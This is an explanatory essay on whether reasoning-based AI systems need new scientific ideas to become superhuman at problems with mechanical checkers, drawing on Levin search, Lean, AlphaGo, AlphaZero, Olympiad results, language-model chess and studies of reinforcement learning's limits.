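# Do reasoning-based AI systems need further scientific breakthroughs to become superhuman at defined problems?

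## What counts as a defined problem, superhuman performance and a breakthrough

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long intermediate working before it answers. Developers train these models largely on problems whose answers a machine can check. By the end of 2026 the strongest had settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) discussed it the next day. In November an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, appeared in a form that a computer could check (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026).

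These results reopened an older argument. Some researchers think that more computing power and steady improvements to known methods will be enough for AI systems to outdo people at any problem with a clear test of success. Others think this will require new scientific ideas. The answer depends largely on what each side means by a problem with a clear test, by "superhuman" and by a new idea.

### Problems that come with a checker

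A defined problem is one that comes with a procedure for deciding whether a proposed solution is correct. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which led to the 1956 conference that gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, described a well-defined problem as one whose proposed answers a machine can test. Most later work follows the definition that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), where a problem is well defined if it comes with "some systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable". His examples were theorem proving and games with precise rules.

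In practice the procedure is a checker, and checkers vary in quality. A checker may be a program that verifies a proof line by line, a suite of tests that software must pass, an answer key, or a panel of experts. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, the official judges graded AI solutions by the criteria they used for the human contestants, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). A panel is slower than a program and can make mistakes, but it still gives a verdict on the answer.

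Minsky treated separately the case where we can only compare two attempts and say which is better. Such a comparison sets no goal, so the problem is not well defined in the strict sense, but we can still ask a machine to do its best within a time limit. Making a program run faster is a task of this kind, since each attempt gets a score but no score completes the task. Epoch AI observes that a test built on such a task stays useful after machines pass the human baseline.

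A problem can have a mechanical test for solutions and still be ill structured in other ways. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six features of a well-structured problem, and such a test is the first. The others concern how the solver reaches a solution, such as whether one can specify in advance every state it might consider and every piece of knowledge it might use. Proving a theorem meets the first criterion if a mechanical proof checker is available. It often fails the later ones, because a good prover may borrow an analogy from another proof or move the problem into a different branch of mathematics. Simon wrote that ingenuity generally requires such moves. A defined problem can therefore demand as much invention as any other, because its definition specifies how to recognise a solution but not how to find one.

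Choosing a good research question is different from solving a defined problem. A checker can decide whether a proof of a precisely stated theorem holds, but no comparable procedure decides whether the theorem was worth proving. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, points out that journals consider both whether a paper's mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting, while proof-checking software checks only whether it is correct. The software will certify even a trivial statement, such as that 17 plus 18 equals 35. Simon thought that much of the effort in problem solving goes into giving a problem its structure and only a fraction into solving it. If he was right, a machine that excels at defined problems takes over a part of research, and the size of that part is open to argument.

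### Why the obstacle is cost

Minsky remarked that in one sense all well-defined problems are trivial. If a solution exists, a blind search that checks every possibility will eventually find it. But the search can take far too long. By the estimates he cited, a full search of the game of checkers involves about 10⁴⁰ move choices, and a full search of chess about 10¹²⁰. A computer made of every particle in the galaxy could not finish the chess search in any reasonable time, and Minsky concluded that better hardware alone would not be enough.

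In the early 1970s the mathematician Leonid Levin found a much cleverer form of blind search. It runs every possible computer program side by side as a candidate solver. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the running time, so a 10-bit program gets roughly a thousandth of the time and a 20-bit program roughly a millionth. The checker tests each answer the programs produce, and the search stops at the first one that passes.

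Suppose the best possible solver for some problem is a program of L bits. The search does not know which program that is, but it is running it, with a share of about one part in 2ᴸ. It must therefore finish within about 2ᴸ times the period that the best solver would have needed alone. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state the bound as

T(universal search) ≤ 2ᴸ × T(best solver).

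The factor 2ᴸ depends on the solver's length, not on the puzzle's size, so theorists call it a constant and call Levin's search optimal up to a constant factor. For every problem with a fast checker, one fixed procedure with no knowledge of any subject is in this sense as good as the best specialist method.

The constant is about 10³⁰ even for a 100-bit program, which is about a dozen typed characters and too short for any serious method of proving theorems. If that program solved a problem in one second, universal search would be guaranteed to solve it only within about three trillion times the age of the universe.

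Levin himself is less sure that the constant has to be so large. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), he grants that each wasted bit in a solver's description doubles the time. But he has a feeling that human brains have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing, since they evolved for jumping about in trees and people still proved Fermat's Last Theorem. No one has settled the formal question of whether some search algorithm exists that no rival can beat tenfold, even on a selected infinite set of cases.

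Learning can shrink the factor. An experienced solver can describe a useful method briefly by reusing parts it already has, much as a mathematician can say "by induction" where a beginner needs a page. Achille and Soatto prove an idealised version of this. In their setting, the greatest possible speed-up from training, measured in doublings, equals the number of bits that the training data share with the solution. Thirty shared bits could therefore make the search up to about a billion times faster. The theorem applies to an ideal learner with access to a checker, and it doesn't show how close any real model comes. Achille and Soatto also warn that as computing power grows, a system can solve more problems by brute force while learning less and less that carries over to others, so success per unit of time or computation is a better measure of progress than success alone.

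For a defined problem that has a solution, some amount of computation is always sufficient. A sceptic who says that computation will not solve such a problem can sensibly mean only that it would take an impractical amount. Whether that is true depends on how far training can reduce the amount needed.

### How a reasoning model works

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers, learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. To predict the next line of a proof or a program well, it has to pick up a good deal of mathematics and programming. The pretrained model has a broad store of methods and facts but no particular tendency to use them carefully.

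A model that must answer at once can do little calculation, but if it writes out its working first, it can use each line to produce the next. Achille and Soatto give a small example, in which a model must find the largest number that makes x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120 equal zero. The model recalls a theorem that limits the whole-number candidates to divisors of 120 and starts trying them. The expression equals 52 when x is 1 and 0 when x is 2. The model then divides out the factor (x − 2), splits the remaining x² + 7x − 60 into (x + 12)(x − 5), and answers 5. The text mixes instructions, results and comments in a way no ordinary program does. It need not be a faithful record of the calculation inside the network, since models sometimes reach the right answer after writing only dots.

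Reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes this working more effective. The model attempts a problem many times, and a checker marks each attempt, in the simplest scheme giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. Training then adjusts the network to make the kind of working that led to accepted answers more likely. No human has to write out a solution, but the method needs problems with reliable checkers, which is one reason progress has been fastest in mathematics and code.

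After training, developers and users can still get better results by using more computation, either letting the model work for longer or having it make more attempts. Extra attempts are especially valuable with a checker, because someone can use it to immediately pick out a correct answer that would otherwise go unrecognised among hundreds of wrong ones. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand independent tries, a thousand tries give a 63% chance of at least one success and three thousand give 95%. Real attempts by the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the actual gain is usually smaller than in this calculation.

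An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a search engine or a program that executes code. It acts, reads the result and decides what to do next, perhaps over thousands of steps, and several agents can divide a problem among them. Achille and Soatto note that, for a given model and hardware, the cost of solving a problem rises roughly with the amount of text the agent generates.

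### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

The strictest checker in wide use in mathematics is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can verify every step. As Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), every step of such a formal proof can be traced to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small central program, the kernel, accepts or rejects the proof. Proofs can use results from a shared library, mathlib, which by October 2026 held nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

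Until recently, most mathematics could not be checked mechanically because translating it into a form the checker could read took too much work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI systems now do the translating. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Its system had produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Because translation now takes much less human work, mechanical checkers can be used on many more problems, and so can training and search methods that rely on them.

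Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example in which two lines of code appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem and Lean accepts them as a well-formed statement. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would reject any attempted proof of it. If a statement were instead true but much weaker than its author meant, Lean would accept a correct proof of it.

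Someone who knows Lean can usually spot such a slip in a short statement, but long ones are harder to check. In November 2026, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of definitions that mathlib did not yet contain. Lean code can also leave out the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. Xena counts about 38 such cases among 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, though OpenAI had not said that the code for these covered the main theorem. One of these papers proves a conjecture open since 1960, while its code covers a corollary. "Checked in Lean" is strong evidence for whatever the code states, so a reader has to find out what the code states before relying on it.

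The Lean Language Reference advises a stricter routine for AI-written proofs that no person has reviewed. A person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then rebuilds the proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The manual lists what users must still trust, including the logic, the software that implements it and the person who wrote the statement. Breitner notes that people found a short spike of bugs in that software in 2026.

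### Three meanings of "superhuman"

Superhuman means better than the best human, but the comparison has to specify the conditions for each side. In a chess match, both players have the same clock and rules, so a program that wins has beaten the human on equal terms. A company might instead run thousands of copies of a model for weeks on a task that an expert does alone in an afternoon. If the model's result is better, the model is superhuman if we ignore the resources used. That matters a great deal if the result is valuable, but much less for judging whether the model is more efficient than the expert. A system can also solve a problem that no human had solved.

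These achievements do not imply one another. A chess program can beat everyone alive without settling any open question. A model that solves one open problem in a hundred may still fail at exercises that are routine for a good graduate student. A problem that no human had solved may be a conjecture that generations of mathematicians worked on, or a question that only a handful of people had read. Epoch AI therefore asks for problems in its collection that people have tried and failed to solve, with answers that a program can check.

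The best-known scale of machine ability blurs these differences. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems by performance and breadth. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.) The top level, "superhuman", requires a system to outperform all humans, and the narrow version requires this only on a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. The paper places three systems in the narrow version: AlphaZero and Stockfish, which play board games, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The level below requires performance at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults and includes Deep Blue and AlphaGo, although both had beaten world champions.

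The table doesn't specify limits on time, money or computing power, so "outperforms 100% of humans" could describe a win with equal resources or a win regardless of the resources used. Neither description fits AlphaFold well, because people determine protein structures by experiment and don't compete at predicting them by eye. The scale also doesn't cover solving open problems. Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate, and others classify the same systems differently. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts AlphaGo as superhuman in its single domain, but reserves "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass people across virtually everything.

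Systems are also hard to classify by breadth. A reasoning model that proves theorems, writes software and does physics calculations is hardly narrow, but it may fall well short of general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize Morris and colleagues for treating generality as all or nothing, and propose five degrees of it instead. For defined problems, it is safest to name the task and the terms each time.

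### More computation, refinement or breakthrough

Developers can improve a system by applying the same recipe with more computation, through a larger model, longer training or more attempts per problem, or by making many small refinements to the recipe. They can also improve it through a breakthrough, a new method that produces a result that more computation and small refinements could not have produced at any price people could pay. The definition includes this spending limit because Levin's search, given unlimited computation, would eventually produce any checkable result.

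Researchers usually measure refinements and breakthroughs together as algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that give the same performance for less computation. The two are hard to separate, even in the most celebrated example, the shift in language models from the LSTM to the transformer that began in 2017. The LSTM is a network that reads text in sequence and carries a running memory, while the transformer can relate every word in a passage directly to the others. Almost everyone regards this shift as a major step, but it is unclear how much of later progress it explains.

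*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, analysed 230 published models statistically. It estimated that an older design would need about seven times as much computation as a transformer to reach the same performance. Over nine years, all improvements in method together had reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 20,000. Because such factors multiply, their shares of progress are compared using logarithms, and log 7 ÷ log 20,000 is about 20%. By this measure, the transformer was equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average pace. Progress did not clearly slow after the transformer arrived, which is consistent with many contributions accumulating.

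Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached nearly the opposite view by experiment. They trained small models and removed later refinements one at a time. Most refinements had saved less than a factor of two, and all of them together less than a factor of ten. They also compared LSTMs with transformers at increasing sizes and found that the gap widened. It was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target, 29-fold at a harder one and, by extrapolation to the computing budgets of 2023, 352-fold. They attributed a further 3.7-fold gain to Chinchilla scaling, a corrected rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training text. The switch to transformers and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88% of the logarithm of all the gains they could reconstruct.

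The transformer's estimated advantage is a factor of 7 in one study and 352 in the other. Much of the disagreement comes from reducing that advantage to a single number. If the advantage grows with the amount of computation used, the transformer was a moderate improvement for a small laboratory in 2017 and an enormous one for a large company six years later, and most of its benefit appeared only because companies kept spending. Gundlach and colleagues add that the measured speed of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison, and can look exponential against one baseline and zero against another. Their figure of 352 is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, so the exact value deserves little weight, though the finding that the advantage grows with computation is better supported.

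Chinchilla scaling is also hard to classify. It corrected an earlier estimate of how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data, but introduced no new kind of network. People counting breakthroughs might include it for its effect or leave it out as careful bookkeeping. Both studies cover only pretraining and end in 2023, before reasoning models, so neither can show whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers was a new idea or an old one at a larger scale.

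### What to ask of each case

Five questions help to establish what a particular success shows about the need for new ideas.

1. What was the checker? It matters how reliable it was, and also whether the system could consult it during the work or met it only at the end.
2. Who was the human benchmark? It might be a world champion, a group of recruited experts with a few hours to spare, or everyone who had ever tried the problem.
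3. What was new in the system? A general model that anyone can use gives different evidence from a machine that specialists built for one task, and companies do not always disclose enough to tell.
4. What did it cost? The bill should include the failed attempts, as well as the problems on which the same system got nowhere.
5. What did humans contribute? Somebody chose the problem. They may also have suggested the line of attack, written the formal statement or published the earlier theorem that made the last step possible.

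## Go, chess and the Mathematical Olympiad: specialist systems and what replaced them

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. It searched possible continuations and scored the resulting positions using a formula written by hand. With 480 purpose-built chess chips it could examine over 200 million positions a second, so it seemed to have won because of its computing power.

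Much less computing power would have been enough to beat Kasparov. In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, Carlini (2026) ran an adapted copy of Stockfish, a leading chess program today, on a 1995 desktop processor and estimated its strength at 3300 Elo, give or take 87. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should win about three games in four. Kasparov's rating was just under 2800, so Stockfish on the old processor should have taken about 95% of the points against him.

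That gain came from thirty years of work on choosing which moves to examine and judging the positions they lead to. We can't tell from the experiment whether most of it came from a few large ideas or many small ones, and the programmers had much faster machines to test on. But Deep Blue had already beaten the best human with hand-written knowledge and a great deal of hardware, an approach that failed in Go.

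### AlphaGo: learning to judge a position

A chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, compared with about 250 and 150 in Go. Judging who is ahead is also harder in Go, and according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had found rules of thumb that worked. The best Go programs reached the level of strong amateurs using Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a position by playing many quick games from it to the end and counting the wins.

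Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, added two neural networks to this search. One, a policy network, proposes moves. The team at Google DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. They then improved a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself.

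A value network estimates who is winning. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results and did badly on new positions. They fixed this by generating 30 million self-play games and taking one position from each. The finished network came close to the accuracy of playing out many games with the improved policy network, with 15,000 times less computation.

AlphaGo combines the two in its search. At each step down the tree it follows the move with the highest value of

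Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, P is the probability the policy network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search tries a move with a high P early, but after nine tries the move's bonus has fallen to a tenth of its initial value, and the search keeps choosing it only if its results are good. AlphaGo then plays the move it has tried most often.

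AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Many had thought that a win over a professional was at least a decade away. A later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

AlphaGo is a good candidate for a breakthrough, even though tree search, move prediction and learning from self-play all existed before it. Earlier policy networks were shallow, and earlier value functions were simple weighted sums. The strongest evidence that the new combination mattered is that AlphaGo's improved policy network, playing without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, the best open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. By contrast, AlphaGo running on more than twenty times the hardware won 77% of games against its single-machine version, a gain of about 210 Elo points.

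### AlphaZero: turning search into training

AlphaGo started by learning from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

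A single network now does both jobs. Given a position, it returns a probability for every move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. A tree search guided by both then produces π, the share of its simulations that went through each move. AlphaZero plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

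(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The term −π · log p is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The last term keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing too large, and c sets its strength.

The search looks ahead, so its choice is usually better than the network's first guess. The network learns to imitate the search, which gives the next search a better starting point. This loop needs no human examples and no teacher stronger than the system. It was the main new idea after AlphaGo.

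AlphaZero surpassed the 2016 version of Stockfish at chess after four hours of training. The training used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, plus 64 newer ones to update the network, and would have taken a single chip more than two years. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat the shogi champion program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. In the chess match, both programs had a minute per move, but AlphaZero ran on four of Google's chips and Stockfish ran on 64 threads on ordinary processors. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, though each AlphaZero evaluation took far more arithmetic.

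*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. However, the team trained a separate network for each game, and a chess network could not play Go. Some older methods also survived. The chess program Stockfish kept its traditional search and adopted a neural network to score positions. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's April 2026 rating as 3652 on a list for computer programs, ahead of 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in AlphaZero's style.

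### Why mathematics needed more than AlphaZero

AlphaZero's loop is harder to apply to theorem proving than to chess, even though a proof checker such as Lean can identify a valid proof as clearly as the rules of chess identify checkmate. The next line of a proof can introduce almost any formula, definition or auxiliary object, whereas a chess player chooses from a short list of legal moves. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof therefore uses a language model to propose a manageable number of Lean steps, which a search explores much as AlphaZero explores moves. Lean rejects invalid steps and lists what is still left to prove.

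Self-play also gives a program an opponent of its own strength, so it wins and loses often and can learn from both. A theorem's difficulty is fixed, and if it is too hard, every attempt fails and the program has nothing to learn from. On difficult problems, AlphaProof therefore generated many related variants and trained on them while still working on the original, as Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score* explains. Solving an easier variant could teach it a technique that the original needed.

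A chess program makes its own practice positions by playing, but a prover needs statements to prove, and people had written few suitable ones in Lean. The team used a version of Google's language model Gemini to turn about one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, according to DAIR.AI's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. Many of these did not need to match the original problem exactly, because a mistranslated statement is still a precise one that Lean can check, which makes it useful practice.

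Google DeepMind (2024) tested AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Together they solved four of the six problems, reaching the level of a silver medallist. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem of the contest.

The AI systems did not work under contest conditions. Skuse reports in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that people first had to translate each problem into formal language by hand. AlphaGeometry 2 then needed 19 seconds for its problem and AlphaProof needed three days for its three, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

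AlphaProof took its training loop from AlphaZero, but its practice problems and proposed proof steps depended on language models that had learned from human text. More self-play could not have supplied either. AlphaProof also trained on variants of the problem it was trying to solve. This was a further idea, but a modest one, because it applied reinforcement learning on checkable answers to one problem at a time.

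### General models at the Olympiad, 2025 and 2026

A year later, general reasoning models did better without using a formal language. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, as Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the time limit.

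The Olympiad's own committee graded Google's solutions. OpenAI did not officially enter and relied on three outside graders who had won Olympiad medals, according to GDN Online. AlphaProof could use Lean to check every step, whereas the 2025 systems had to check the soundness of their own arguments before submitting them.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the company's model worked without tools or internet access. OpenAI also said that it had not built the model for the Olympiad and had used only general-purpose techniques. Outsiders could not test that claim, because the company did not publish the method. Skuse writes that both companies' systems used large-scale tree search to explore thousands of lines of reasoning. If so, they kept more of AlphaGo's approach than "general-purpose" suggests. Still, the two laboratories reached the same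 score within days, so the result probably did not depend on a single secret technique.

Neither system was superhuman at the contest, since five human contestants had perfect scores. But Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University and visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, thought mathematicians were less than a year from using AI to solve open research problems, according to the South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold*. The unit distance result came ten months later.

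At the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores, Huawei with its system Celia and the social media company RedNote with its model dots-note-3.0. RedNote said that it received the problems only after the human contestants finished, that the rules forbade human help, and that the organisers graded the answers. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the fullest account, adds that the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported a perfect 42 points for each. Das's test is weaker evidence because it was outside the official process, but it suggests that a perfect score was no longer unusual.

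Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42, the maximum, so the Olympiad can show that a machine matches the best young mathematicians but not that it is better.

In programming contests, AI systems have come closer to a superhuman result on equal terms. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, teams of three students had five hours to solve twelve problems, and a test program checked every submission. OpenAI reported that its system solved all twelve, and Google DeepMind reported that its system solved ten. The best student team solved eleven. The AI systems had the same time limit as the students, but each student team had to share a single computer.

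### How well language models play chess

General models have replaced specialist systems at the Olympiad, but not at chess. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard, tests language models by giving them the board as text and asking for a move, without help from an engine (a chess-playing program). The top language model is Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, with a rating of 2243. The leaderboard converts this to roughly 2130 on the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation, which is the level of a strong club player. The 2243 rating is based on only 13 games, and its error range is 2038 to 2449.

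In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) made a second set of measurements by having each model play 32 games against engines of varying strength. They put the median grandmaster's rating at 2730 and that of the median FIDE master, two titles lower, at 2470.

| Player | Bhaskar and colleagues | chessbenchllm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2243 (13 games) |
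| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 2178 (18 games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 1996 (61 games) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 1867 (11 games) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 1587 (23 games) |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 | – |

Both sets of ratings use scales from the online chess site Lichess, one for fast games and the other for slow games. They agree closely on Gemini 3.1 Pro but differ by almost 500 points on GPT-5.6 Sol. Prompts, opponents and small samples could all contribute to the gap, so small differences in the table mean little. Every model is still well below the median grandmaster, and even further below the best human.

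The models also attempt illegal moves, which strong players almost never do. Claude Fable 5.2's first choice of move was legal 98.2% of the time. If these errors are independent, it would attempt at least one illegal move in about half of 40-move games. chessbenchllm allows one retry, and a second illegal move loses the game.

Language models' chess strength has not kept pace with their general ability. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model that names a move without written reasoning, still has a rating of 1643 on the leaderboard. No reasoning model there passed it until Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. *Game Arena* (2026) used Stockfish to find where ten leading models lost ground, and reports that the main differences appeared after the opening. This fits the idea that models benefit from familiar opening moves at first and then have to calculate.

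Existing methods can train a transformer to play very strong chess, so the design itself is not the obstacle. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* describes a transformer that Google DeepMind trained only for chess. It has 270 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of a leading language model's size, and reached a rating of 2895 on Lichess without searching ahead. Bhaskar and colleagues note, however, that attempts to train ordinary language models to play chess have produced only modest strength. It remains open whether a general model could reach grandmaster level by reasoning in words if a company made that a priority.

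The chess system QUEEN shows how hard it can be to tell which component's strength a test measures. It joins a small language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero, and the language model reads that network's internal signals before choosing and explaining a move. QUEEN reached a rating of 2697. The Leela network alone is rated 2987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026).

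The 514 in that headline does not describe the finished QUEEN without its chess network. Bhaskar and colleagues removed the network from an early version, before most of the training. With the network, that early version had a rating of 1782. The network was clearly essential, but QUEEN did more than copy it. In 1,000 positions with several nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 538.

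A model with access to a computer could also write a chess engine. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) reports that coding agents built working engines in many languages. The best, written in Java, was rated about 2096 Elo. The ratings are on different scales, but this engine is not obviously stronger than the best language models are when they choose moves themselves.

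A chess engine that the model writes itself is the model's achievement in programming, just as AlphaZero was its developers' achievement even though none of them could play at its level. The engine's play also counts as the model's performance if the task is to win at chess by any available means, but it does not show that the model can judge a position. If the model downloads Stockfish instead, nearly all of the playing strength comes from Stockfish's developers, and the result shows only that the model can find and run a program. Lean helps in a different way, because it checks whether a proof step is valid but the prover still has to find the step, whereas Stockfish supplies the move.

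## The 2025 experiments said to show a ceiling on reasoning models

Three months before general reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning on checkable answers had taught the models they tested nothing fundamentally new. In June, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely at simple puzzles once the puzzles become large enough. Some readers took these papers as proof that reasoning models had a ceiling that only new methods would raise.

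### Why a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves

A ceiling seemed likely because of the way this training works. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. Attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if the checker accepts its answer and 0 if not. Its score is then

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

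Training makes the text of attempts with positive scores more likely and the text of attempts with negative scores less likely.

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it scores +2.65, so a rare success gets a stronger push than a common one. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every score is zero. The model learns nothing from that problem, however close some of the attempts came. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

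A model trained with ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this removes most of the training signal from the problems the model could learn most from. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success, and at a rate of once in a thousand, more than 99% contain none. AlphaProof had the same difficulty with hard theorems and overcame it by practising on easier variants, which ordinary GRPO does not do.

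### Measuring what a model can do in many attempts

To find out whether training has added an ability, researchers need to know what the model could do before, including things it did only rarely. They use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then for that problem

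pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A 1% chance per attempt gives about a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. In practice nobody knows p, so researchers generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct attempt out of four, for instance, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

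A model can do better than another at k = 1 and worse at large k. For example, a model that always solves the same 30 problems out of 100 and never solves the others scores 30% with either one attempt or 256. A model that solves each of the 100 problems a tenth of the time scores 10% with one attempt and almost 100% with 256. Yue and colleagues found that training had moved real models from the second pattern towards the first.

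### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. The six sets of math problems ranged from school word problems to AIME, an American contest for strong secondary-school students. The team also tested programming and questions about images, starting from models that had already been trained to follow instructions.

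On a single attempt, the trained models were well ahead. But as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The team also followed one 7-billion model through its training on a set of competition problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
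|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, most of the single-attempt gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at 256 attempts came later.

The trained models mostly solved problems that the base models could also solve. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved. For only two problems, the team also checked how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found them among the kinds of text it was most likely to produce.

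Yue and colleagues explain the pattern by contrasting language models with systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from random play. There are so many possible texts that a language model starting from random output would almost never earn a reward, so training has to start from a pretrained model. Pretraining makes success possible, but it also limits the search, because attempts that differ greatly from what the pretrained model tends to write usually turn into nonsense and score zero.

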